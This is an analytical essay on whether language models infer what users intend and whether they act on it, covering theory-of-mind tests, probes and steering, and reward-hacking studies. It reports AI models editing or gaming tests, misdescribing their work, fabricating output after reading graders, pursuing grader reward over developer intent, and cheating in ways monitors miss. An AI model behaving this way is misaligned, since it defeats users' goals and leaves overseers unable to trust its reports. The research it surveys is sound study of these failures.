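Hu and colleagues argue that researchers disagree about theory of mind in language models largely because they ask different questions. Kosinski and Ullman could both have been right, because most of the favourable evidence shows that models give the same answers as people, while most of the unfavourable evidence comes from altered tests that researchers designed to find out whether models reach those answers the way people do.

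Suppose a program answers multiplication questions from a table, and its developers add the correct answer every time it fails. Its test scores will keep rising, although it never learns to multiply. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" a test. It is a particular risk with commercial models, because a company may train a model on examples that critics have published, and outsiders can't tell whether a later success reflects better reasoning. Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models that nobody is still updating. This is good advice for scientists, but it excludes many of the most capable models.

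They would prefer tests to focus on computation, partly because nobody could test every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. If a system uses a general method, we have some reason to expect it to work in untested cases. One of their examples is a benchmark that trains a model on scenes where someone saves effort by crossing a bridge over a pit, then tests it on scenes where someone goes through a hole in a barrier.

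It seems too strict, however, to require an AI system to reason as people do. A user whose thesis survives has no reason to care whether the assistant reasoned that way. The assistant's method only has to work for the next user as well, and the consistency test for GPT-4o measured something close to this without requiring human-like reasoning.

Researchers can sometimes examine a model's computation directly. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, studied how two open models, mainly Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights, solve false-belief tasks. They found that one group of components in the middle of the network tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and that another group, in later layers, retrieves the answer.

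The same pattern appeared when the models reasoned about out-of-date photographs, which involve no one's point of view, and in tasks with no natural language. So Qwen2.5 did more than repeat memorised stories about Sally, but it did not use machinery specific to minds. Whether this counts against it depends on what the test is meant to show. Sally's belief and an old photograph are alike in an important way, since both represent the room as it was before the sandwich moved. But Sally will also act on her belief, and recognising that the belief is out of date does not explain why she wants the sandwich.

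### Why the results scatter

Every test of reasoning about minds also tests something else. To answer the question about the transparent popcorn bag correctly, a model has to combine what it knows about Sam with the fact that people can see through clear plastic. A wrong answer may come from a problem with either part. Hu and colleagues warn that as models improve, researchers write more complicated tests to expose their weaknesses, which makes failures harder to interpret.

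A model can also pass a test without reasoning about what anyone believes. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom without Anne knowing, a model may correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually kept there.

Written tests create another problem because readers assume, following Grice's principle, that a writer mentions things for a reason. If the story about the transparent bag adds that Sam can't smell or taste what is inside, which nobody would remark on in real life, a reader may conclude that Sam has to rely on the label. In another test item, a hard drive of audio files is "confusingly" labelled as video. An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, and the expected answer is that she believes him. But the word "confusingly" encourages the reader to expect someone to be confused. A model could fail such items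 by inferring what the writer meant, which is a skill we want an assistant to have.

We shouldn't expect one score to summarise all this. Babarczy and colleagues cite research suggesting that even the Strange Stories measure a cluster of abilities in people. Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship between models' rankings on the director and triangle tasks, although nine models are too few to rule one out.

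Results also depend on how much prompting a model gets. People attribute goals to moving shapes without being asked to, and find it hard to stop. Language models have often needed an explicit instruction to consider another point of view, as several did with the director's blocks. Most tests give that instruction by asking what a character thinks or where she will look. The user who types "delete old drafts" does not tell the assistant to consider what the user believes is in the folder, so the assistant has to raise that question itself.

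## Knowing what is intended and acting on it

An agent that deletes a user's "old drafts" folder containing chapter four may not have worked out that the user wanted to keep the chapter. It may have worked this out but not used that information when writing the command. Or it may have known what the user wanted but pursued something else, such as a high score for freeing disk space.

The user loses the chapter each time, but the remedies differ. More information should help an agent that failed to infer the intention. A reminder may be enough for one that inferred it but didn't act on it. Neither will help much if the agent is pursuing a score, because it already knows what the user wants.

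### Probes and steering

To find out whether a model has inferred an intention that it doesn't act on, researchers have to look inside it. As a language model processes a message, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe usually works by giving each of these numbers a weight and adding up the results. If researchers want to know whether a user hopes for appreciation or criticism, the probe calculates

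P(appreciation) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, w·h is the weighted sum and b is a constant. The researchers adjust w and b until the formula gives high probabilities for people who want appreciation and low ones for people who want criticism. They then try it on new messages.

A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), a study of how language models handle geometric drawings, adds that an accurate probe doesn't by itself show that the model learned the relevant representation in pre-training.

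Steering tests whether the information affects what the model does. While the model is writing, researchers change its activations to

h′ = h + αv

where v is a direction that they think stands for something, such as a wish for appreciation, and α sets how hard they push. If v stands for that wish and the model's replies depend on it, a larger α should produce more appreciative replies.

### Wanting appreciation and getting advice

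Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, applied both methods to six small open models. In each test message, someone shared an object they had made. Each message had two versions that ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one version the sender began by mentioning that they were proud of the object, and in the other they began by asking for blunt criticism. Kwon used 60 objects and eight wordings of each opening.

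To check that the probe wasn't just picking up particular words, Kwon trained it on seven pairs of wordings and tested it on the eighth. It still identified the sender's wish with an accuracy of 1.00 in all six models. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.48, no better than guessing.

The replies were less impressive. Qwen2.5-3B, an Alibaba model with 3 billion weights, respected the wish for appreciation only 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Steering raised the figure to 98%.

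| Model | Respected the wish for appreciation | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Only the first three models had a clear gap. The others usually respected the wish already, and steering made no reliable difference to them. An automatic measure produced these scores. Three people also judged a sample of replies from Qwen2.5-3B without knowing which came from the steered model. By their majority vote, steering raised the rate from 0.71 to 1.00.

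Kwon also tested whether the probe was just detecting a request, since only the people who wanted criticism had asked for anything. When both kinds of sender made a request, such as "please just celebrate this with me", accuracy was still between 0.90 and 1.00 in the four models tested. In another version, the sender never stated a wish but mentioned that the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going in their portfolio. The probe scored between 0.87 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 for counting words. The models had apparently used the situation to infer what the sender wanted, much as Grice's hearers do.

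Versions of two models that had only been pre-trained gave almost the same result, 0.99. This fits Andreas's argument that a model learns to infer writers' intentions because doing so helps it predict text.

The steering results are harder to interpret because when Kwon pushed the models towards appreciation, they also withheld criticism from people who had asked for it. The share of these people who received feedback fell from 0.77 to 0.07 in one Qwen model, from 0.80 to 0.12 in another, and from 0.68 to 0.42 in Llama. The steered Qwen models were therefore treating nearly everyone as if they wanted appreciation, which is different from responding better to what each person wanted. Kwon acknowledges that steering can override an explicit request.

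In the same results, the two unsteered Qwen models offered feedback to about four-fifths of the people who wanted it and to 35% to 40% of those who didn't. The models therefore took the sender's wish into account, but gave it too little weight.

A plain instruction describing the sender's wish worked about as well as steering, raising Qwen2.5-3B's score to 0.93. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 0.45. Kwon suggests that the model treated the vaguer instruction as permission to help.

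The experiment covers one main contrast, with two answers the researcher chose in advance. When Kwon tried another contrast, between people who wanted a problem heard and people who wanted it solved, the probe scored between 0.71 and 0.86. But pushing the activations in random directions changed the replies about as much as pushing them in the learned direction. So there is good evidence that these models represent several kinds of wish, but evidence from steering for only some of them. Nobody outside the companies can run the same experiment on the leading commercial models, because it requires access to their activations.

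### Robots, tools and boxes

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports a similar gap in two models that control robots, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The robots often went for the wrong object, although a probe could identify the right one from the models' activations with nearly perfect accuracy. The models had therefore not lost the instruction altogether. This result is weaker evidence of understanding than Kwon's, because the instruction named the object and the probe read the activations for the instruction itself.

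*ASA* (2026) found that a probe could detect almost perfectly whether a request required an outside tool, such as a search engine, but the models didn't reliably call one. The paper points out that a call has to follow a strict format. A model that got the format wrong might have inferred the user's intention and tried to act on it, but made what OpenAI calls an execution error.

Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, used a simulated room with two boxes, one containing money, to test 11 models that accept images. One character knew which box to choose and had to help or mislead the other by moving, looking, making facial expressions and, every third round, answering questions. The other character got whichever box it had come closest to.

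The largest model tested, a version of InternVL with 14 billion weights, moved and looked clearly towards the right box when it was supposed to help. But the other character's choice was almost unrelated to these signals. None of the 11 models both gave clear signals and responded to them. A reference system with a separate, purpose-built component for reasoning about beliefs did both.

The paper's title suggests that the models had the right beliefs about each other and failed to act on them. However, the main results measure the characters' signals and choices and don't separately measure the accuracy of their beliefs. A character that ignored a helpful glance may not have understood it. The study also had no human players, and it tested no models with more than 15 billion weights, so it provides little evidence about the leading systems.

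### When o3 answered "no"

Stronger models can at least explain what they have done. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published by the nonprofit METR in June 2025, describes how OpenAI's o3 cheated on programming tasks. On one task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program but instead returned the answer that the scoring software had already worked out. When METR asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" in all ten attempts.

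METR concluded that such models understand what users want but seem misaligned with users' goals. That interpretation is reasonable, but the answers alone don't establish it. A question asked afterwards may have prompted o3 to consider something that played no part in its decision. In the experiment with the director's blocks, several models did not use what the director could see until the researchers asked about it. On some of METR's other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating matched the user's intentions.

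METR also tried reminding o3 before it started. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results for one task:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

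Each prompt had only 20 runs, so the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs. But if o3 had just forgotten to consider what the user wanted, we would expect these reminders to have helped more. People who tried METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

Models' accounts of themselves can also be too generous. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which models had to find hidden strings of text in simulated computer systems without breaking certain rules. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases. When AISI asked the models about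 this afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI allows that some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

### What models write while they work

The reasoning a model writes during a task is better evidence of what it knew at the time. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven recent models 20 short programming tasks that they couldn't complete honestly. Each came with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a palindrome detector was supposed to ignore punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

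The model was told to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Ozer and Nti counted a run as cheating if the model edited the tests or rewrote its program to pass the faulty test.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheating runs in which the model clearly told the user about the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
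| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

In 97% of the 467 cheating runs, the model's reasoning identified the conflict between the test and the specification. But a model can recognise that two instructions conflict without knowing which one the user would put first, and these instructions supported either choice. A programmer whose manager accepts work only when every test passes might also be unsure.

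Ozer and Nti then added a few words telling the models that the specification took priority, and that they should leave the faulty test failing and explain the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 runs. But the instructions now also described reporting the conflict as an acceptable outcome, so a model aiming only to have its work accepted could comply as easily as one aiming to serve the user. The result therefore doesn't show that the models had only needed to know what the user wanted.

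Other details make the innocent explanation less likely for some models. In about a third of the cheating runs, the model called its approach a hack or cheating, and in a similar share it considered whether anyone would notice. In 53% of Gemini's runs, its final report stated or implied that the program followed the specification. Kimi always disclosed at least part of what it had done and often asked for someone to correct the test. Kimi may have guessed wrongly about which instruction mattered more, but a wrong guess doesn't explain why Gemini misdescribed its work.

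Kimi also cheated less often when the prompt mentioned that a person would review every change to the files. It cheated in 26 of 60 runs with this note and in 57 of 60 without it. The note did not indicate which instruction came first. It may have reminded Kimi to take the specification seriously, or made cheating seem less likely to succeed.

Before the programming tasks, the researchers had asked the models to choose between an honest option and a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi never chose the shortcut. Their answers were good evidence that they could tell which option people would approve of, but did very little to predict what they would do as agents.

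An agent may also recognise a shortcut without recognising that the user wouldn't want it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which agents had exploited them. The agent identified the shortcut or questioned its validity in 59.3% of these runs, but in most of those it presented the shortcut as a successful strategy. It explicitly doubted that the method was valid in only 113 runs (17% of the total).

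*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that cheating in its games was deliberate, partly because a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Repetition rules out chance but not misunderstanding, since a player who has misunderstood the rules will also keep making the same illegal move. The paper also reports that some models stated the rules correctly in their reasoning before breaking them, which is stronger evidence that the cheating was deliberate.

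### Ways to reduce cheating

Explicit instructions work better on some recent models than they did on o3. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible programming problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks in a computer's graphical interface, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with the same kind of instruction, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

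Another approach is to let models skip a task they can't do. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models a set of written tasks, one of which was missing because its file was empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring script, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of an article that didn't exist. When the prompt allowed skipping, the fabrication rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it was 7%. The option worked less well on programming problems.

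Developers can also make cheating harder. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a benchmark on which closing loopholes in the environment reduced cheating by 87.7%. This protects the results without changing what the model is trying to do. Rogero describes agents that looked for other routes when developers blocked one, such as searching other websites for copies of the answers.

The newest Claude models never cheated on that benchmark, but this result may not carry over to other work. Rogero also reports that the software company Cursor had another AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at programming problems. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

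Frequent cheating can make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard software for running agents. METR tried to estimate how long a task would take a person if the model could complete it half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

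Training probably causes some of this behaviour. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, cheating was more common after the training, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The increase was much larger on programming tasks than on others, which makes sense if training had rewarded the models for passing tests.

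Penalising models whenever a monitor catches them cheating may just teach them to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Some developers have instead tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. A model that cheats is then following its instructions, so rewarding it doesn't teach it to disregard what people ask for. Rogero reports that the method reduces other bad behaviour but has gaps, and that researchers don't fully understand why it works.

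### Following the grader or the developer

A model that pursues a high score and one that is guided by its developers' intentions will behave identically as long as the score rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The study used versions of o3 that OpenAI saved during reinforcement learning and that had received no safety training.

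The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader, the automatic process that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor to be honest.

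A model guided by its developers should break the promise more often when it believes the leadership cares most about finishing. A late version of o3 did the opposite, breaking the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model apparently became more sensitive to the grader during training.

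This is the clearest evidence here of a model pursuing something other than what people intended. Both copies received the same task and had learned what both the grader and the developers preferred, so forgetfulness or a vague instruction wouldn't explain the result. The conflict between the two preferences also matters, because if the researchers had changed only the belief about the grader, a well-meaning model might have inferred that users wanted the same thing.

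The result applies to unreleased versions of a 2025 model, mostly on programming tasks. The documents may also have made one authority more convincing than the other, although the researchers matched the documents' length and style. They checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it identified the correct authority every time in their tests on short programming tasks.

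Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5. Using probes, Anthropic found that the model's activations distinguished training tasks that were easy to cheat on from those that weren't. When Anthropic steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Unlike the model in Kwon's experiment, which represented a person's wish but gave it too little weight, Claude Fable 5 represented the scoring process and gave it some weight that its developers would presumably have preferred it to give to the task.

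### Knowing and caring

Writers on AI alignment were arguing about this difference long before language models could follow instructions. Some critics of their warnings had replied that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to know what people meant. Rob Bensinger answered them in a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. His argument was roughly this:

1. A sufficiently capable system could work out what people want.
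2. Being able to work this out doesn't make a system pursue it.
3. Therefore a capable system may know what people want and do something else.

Bensinger added that developers have to give a system its goals before it is capable enough to explain what those goals should have been. They can't rely on the system to correct a mistake in those goals later, because it may understand the mistake and still have no reason to fix it.

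The evidence supports the second premise. The late version of o3 had learned what its developers preferred but usually did what it thought the grader preferred. This establishes that a real system can know what its developers want without pursuing it, which some of Bensinger's opponents doubted. It doesn't establish how often this will happen. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 received the same contradictory tasks as the other models, and in 238 of 240 runs they reported the faulty test to the user.

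Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. In his example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned but mistaken about what the operator wants. By this definition, an agent that deletes chapter four in the honest belief that the user has another copy is also aligned.

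An agent that cheats for a higher score isn't trying to do what people want. It is harder to say whether Qwen2.5-3B was trying to when it offered unwanted advice. Its activations distinguished people who wanted advice from those who didn't more reliably than its replies did. One could describe it as trying to please them and doing it badly, or as following a general habit of offering feedback. Christiano's definition depends on what an assistant is trying to do, which we can usually recognise in a human, but we need something like the experiment on o3 before we can apply the definition to a model.

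In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made some of the earlier warnings less convincing:

1. The warnings assumed that it would be very hard to specify human values, in the sense of producing something that could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can.
2. GPT-4 can do this reasonably well, and developers can consult its judgements.
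3. Therefore an important part of the problem has turned out to be easier than the warnings suggested.

Critics, including Bensinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, replied that they had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting a system to care about them. Barnett had anticipated this reply. He was claiming only that people could now use a model's understanding as a specification of what they wanted, not that anyone had predicted a lack of understanding.

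The disagreement is partly about what particular people meant in essays written years earlier. For building an assistant, it matters more whether a good judge of outcomes can be turned into a good goal. In the expected-value calculation, the value of each outcome had to come from outside the agent, and Barnett's argument implies that a language model could supply it. An agent about to delete "old drafts" could query another model about how bad it would be to lose the only copy of chapter four, and would probably get a sensible answer.

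There is some evidence that language models can recognise when an agent does something its users wouldn't want. Ozer and Nti used two models to judge whether agents had disclosed what they did, and the judges mostly agreed with each other. METR used a model to find cases in which o3 was planning to cheat, and people who checked the flagged cases confirmed them. The judges recognised unwanted behaviour even when the agents went ahead with it, so Barnett seems right that such judgements are now easy to get and often good.

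But a developer who trains an agent to satisfy a judge has given it another score to pursue. The late version of o3 had learned to pursue what its grader rewarded, and a better grader wouldn't change that. If the judge can't open the folder, the agent will score best by describing chapter four as a spare copy. The critics are therefore right that a good specification doesn't determine what the agent will pursue, although it should reduce the number of cases where the score conflicts with the user's intention.

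Neither side can settle the matter by counting how often models cheat under observation. METR found a lot of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol but took some comfort from how open it was. It said it might worry more about a future model that cheated far less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of cheating would be more reassuring if it stayed low when researchers convinced the model that the grader would reward cheating but the user didn't want it.

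## Whether the three abilities form stages

In a common picture of AI, machines learn first to recognise patterns, then to make decisions, and finally to understand people. An agent that knows what its user wants and ignores it doesn't fit this picture. Arend Hintze, a researcher at Michigan State University, described a similar, well-known sequence in *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings* (2016). Reactive machines respond only to the present situation, and machines with limited memory also use past experience. Machines with a theory of mind would come next, followed by self-aware machines. Hintze considered these last two types still in the future.

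Popular guides have repeated the list ever since. In *Understanding the 4 Types of Artificial Intelligence*, Marr (2021) wrote that some of the types "aren't even scientifically possible right now". Coursera's *Types of AI* describes the last two types as conceptual.

Hintze's types don't match the three abilities exactly. His example of a reactive machine is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the late 1990s. It identified the pieces and chose moves, so the lowest stage already includes both recognition and decision-making. But in both schemes, understanding people comes after the abilities that machines already have.

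Someone who calls the abilities stages may mean any of three things:

- Machines acquire them in that order.
- Each depends on the one before.
- Each is harder than the one before.

These claims are independent. A child may learn to swim before learning to ride a bicycle, although cycling doesn't depend on swimming and may be easier.

### The order in machines and in infants

The history of AI doesn't fit the order very well. Deep Blue beat Kasparov about fifteen years before neural networks became good at recognising objects in photographs. By 2009, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had a program that inferred the goals of moving dots much as people do. It chose among only three goals, so it doesn't show that machines in general understood people in 2009, but Deep Blue's decisions were just as narrow. Which ability came first depends on how broadly we define each one.

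Human development doesn't follow the order either. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes the main experiments. In a 1998 study by Amanda Woodward, infants of 5 and 9 months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. The toys then changed places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left again, this time for the bear. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, and reaching left was the familiar movement, so they had apparently expected the hand to go for the ball wherever it was.

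György Gergely and colleagues (1995) showed 12-month-olds a small circle that jumped over an obstacle to reach a big circle. After the researchers removed the obstacle, the infants were surprised if the small circle still jumped instead of going straight. Infants who had seen a shape move inefficiently from the start did not expect it to go straight.

Looking time is an indirect measure, and expecting a hand to go for a ball requires much less than knowing why somebody wants it. The infants also had to tell a ball from a bear, so attributing a goal still required recognising objects. But they could do this years before they could read or play a board game, both of which machines do well.

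Reasoning about beliefs comes later. Children usually pass the test about Sally's sandwich at around four, long after they start to expect hands to reach for particular toys. If human development has stages here, theory of mind spans more than one of them.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues turned experiments like these into a test for both infants and machines. In each episode, the observer watches eight short videos of a simple shape moving around a grid, then a ninth that either fits the shape's earlier behaviour or doesn't. A model's surprise is its largest error in predicting the next frame or movement, and the model succeeds if its surprise is greater for the ending that doesn't fit. As in Woodward's study, that ending usually looks more like the earlier videos, so a model that responds only to appearances will tend to fail.

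The researchers trained three neural networks on about 22,000 practice episodes. A year later, *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) applied a form of inverse planning to the same test. Random guessing would score 50%.

| What the observer should expect | Three neural networks | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
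| An efficient agent takes efficient routes | 82.5–88.8% | 96.0% |
| An agent goes for the object it prefers, wherever it is | 26.3–48.3% | 99.7% |
| A new agent may have different preferences | 48.2–50.3% | 99.2% |
| An agent may settle for another object if it can't reach its favourite | 74.0–81.6% | 99.7% |
| An agent fetches a key only when it needs one | 67.0–79.9% | 98.5% |

The network that scored 26.3% had learned that the agent preferred a place rather than an object, a mistake Woodward's infants avoided. The other two usually predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had preferred before. All three were good at finding short routes, but two of them expected efficient movement even from an agent that had moved inefficiently in all eight videos. The networks had some skill at recognition and planning but could not attribute a preference, as we would expect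 if the abilities form stages.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model succeeded because it estimated each agent's preferences and efficiency separately. If it starts with a count of one blue choice and one red choice for an agent, and the agent then chooses the blue object in all eight videos, it gives blue a probability of (1 + 8)/(2 + 8), or 0.9, for the ninth. If walls surround the blue object, the model rules it out and predicts red. For a new agent, the probability of blue returns to 0.5. Infants of 9 and 13 months also seem to treat preferences as specific to each person, since they form no expectation about a new person's favourite toy from watching someone else.

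The model learned so much from eight videos because its designers had built in the assumptions that agents have preferences and that every step has a cost. They acknowledge that such assumptions are harder to specify in realistic environments.

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues later gave the benchmark to 11-month-olds, who expected agents to pursue objects (*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*). The neural networks in the comparison often expected agents to go to places, according to a 2025 review, *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*. The review also cites 2024 work in which neural networks still had trouble attributing goals.

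Most of these networks learned from videos of shapes, so their scores are weak evidence about language models, which learn from text in which people often explain why they did things. The leading models described the moving triangles poorly, which suggests that they may have similar trouble with silent movement, but that test also had problems.

### How the abilities depend on one another

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their model the positions of the agent, walls and objects directly, so it did not have to recognise them from the videos. The model also calculated how an agent with each possible goal would move, which is the same calculation a robot could use to choose its own moves. Inferring a goal from behaviour therefore depends on some recognition and on a model of how others decide.

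But the observer doesn't have to be good at acting. A football fan may see exactly what a striker is trying to do without being able to do it. According to Gandhi and colleagues, infants' inferences also go well beyond what they have done themselves.

Making good decisions can also depend on understanding intention. Deep Blue could choose good moves without understanding anyone because the rules of chess defined winning. An assistant that chooses for a user has no such rule, so it needs some understanding of the user's goal before it can decide well.

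Even prediction, the most basic use of recognition, can depend on goals. The network that predicted the agent would return to its old place was wrong because it had misidentified the agent's goal. A network that tracked preferences would have made better predictions. Training a system only to predict behaviour may therefore lead it to learn something about goals, as Andreas argued for text.

Inferring intention depends more on recognising patterns than the reverse. Software can flag a suspicious mammogram without information about what the patient wants, but no system can infer a goal from behaviour it can't recognise. A system that reads a typed request doesn't need visual recognition, but it still has to recognise the words.

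### Comparing levels of difficulty

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They compare AI systems with people on nine abilities, each with a scale from level 1, which covers problems AI solved long ago, to level 5, which covers every aspect of the human ability. To reach a level, a system must reliably show most aspects of it. Four of the scales are close to the abilities discussed here.

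| Scale | Current level | What systems at this level can do | What the next level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Interpret and produce correct meanings reliably, with some logic and social reasoning | Interpret context appropriately and discuss complex subjects |
| Vision | 3 | Cope with some variation in lighting and in how objects look | Cope with large variations and improve through feedback |
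| Problem solving | 2 | Solve complex professional problems stated in the field's usual terms | Solve problems described in everyday language and predict people's intentions |
| Social interaction | 2 | Recognise basic signals, detect emotions from tone and context, and adapt slightly | Infer social intent and interpret body language |

Vision is rated level 3 and social interaction level 2, but the levels don't measure difficulty on a common scale, so the gap doesn't show that understanding people is harder. For each ability, the experts placed what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones. The OECD acknowledges that this is indirectly why every ability came out at level 2 or 3. The two ratings therefore show how far AI has progressed along two different lists of achievements.

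The social interaction scale also measures much more than whether a system understands people, including whether it has a body, a memory of past encounters and a consistent identity. The OECD placed GPT-4o at level 2 partly because it has no body and no sense of identity, though neither is very relevant to whether it can work out what somebody means by a typed request.

Intentions also appear on other scales. Predicting them is part of level 3 for problem solving. On the scale for metacognition, which concerns how well a system judges its own knowledge and reasoning, the example for level 2 is an assistant that does a customer's weekly shopping. It replaces unavailable products using what it knows about the customer's preferences, and asks only when in doubt. The OECD's experts rated AI at level 2 overall on this scale, yet those who wrote the social interaction scale concluded that AI "lacks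 theory of mind" and can't infer social intentions. That conclusion is too sweeping, since even the small models in Kwon's experiment distinguished people who wanted praise for a birdhouse from people who wanted criticism.

None of the four scales separates knowing what someone wants from acting on it. An agent could infer a user's purpose perfectly, then cheat for a higher score, and still rate well on inferring intent.

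The ratings are also old, since they describe systems from November 2024. *From PISA to AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, announced an update for early 2026, but no new edition seems to have appeared. Agents' recent progress on freelance projects suggests that at least the problem-solving rating is out of date. The OECD nevertheless used the indicators in May 2026 to compare AI with the requirements of different jobs. AI was furthest from meeting the requirements of jobs that call for contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding, complex decision-making and responsibility. In this comparison, difficult decisions and understanding people appear together rather than one stage apart.

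Machines may also struggle with different tasks than people do. *BabyVision* (2026) used 388 questions to test whether models that accept images have the visual skills that people develop very early. The models did much worse than people despite being strong at high-level reasoning, which the paper calls an "inverted profile of competence". Newer models may have caught up, but the result is a reason not to assume that a system that can do advanced tasks has mastered basic ones.

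Each ability has easy and hard cases. It is easy to guess that someone who pastes in an error message wants a fix, and hard to spot a small tumour on a scan. We can't rank the abilities by difficulty without choosing which cases to compare.

### What remains of the staged picture

As the staged picture implies, a system needs some recognition, and some model of how people choose, before it can infer goals from behaviour. Knowing this helps diagnose an assistant's failures, because an apparent misunderstanding may begin with a misread label or a file it never saw. But better recognition won't necessarily bring understanding. Most of the models in the experiment with the director's blocks could often tell which blocks the director saw, but still moved the wrong one.

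The idea of stages is even less help in predicting whether a system will act on what it understands. If guidance were simply the next stage, we would expect further training to bring a model closer to its developers' intentions. Instead, o3 became more sensitive to the grader as its training went on, and its developers could not have worked out from the order of the stages whether the grader rewarded what they wanted.

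## What the differences mean for deploying AI systems

Someone deciding whether to give an AI system access to their files or email can't settle the matter by asking how advanced the system is. It is more useful to ask four questions about the job:

- Does it mainly require recognising patterns, choosing actions or working out what somebody wants?
- Whose intentions matter?
- How would the system learn them?
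- Can anyone undo a mistake?

The answers are quite different for three familiar kinds of system.

| | Scan reader for breast screening | Automated trading system | Personal agent that can email and buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ability | Recognition | Decision-making, with some recognition of price patterns | Working out what the user wants, as well as recognition and decision-making |
| Whose intentions matter | The screening programme's and the patient's | The firm's and its clients' | The user's, and those of the people it writes to or buys from |
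| How it learns them | People choose the labels and decide what each score leads to | Designers write them into the objective and the limits | From short requests, past messages and answers to questions |
| Undoing a mistake | Further tests can correct a false alarm, but a missed cancer may spread | The firm can only trade again, perhaps at a worse price | The user can return some purchases but can't unsend an email |

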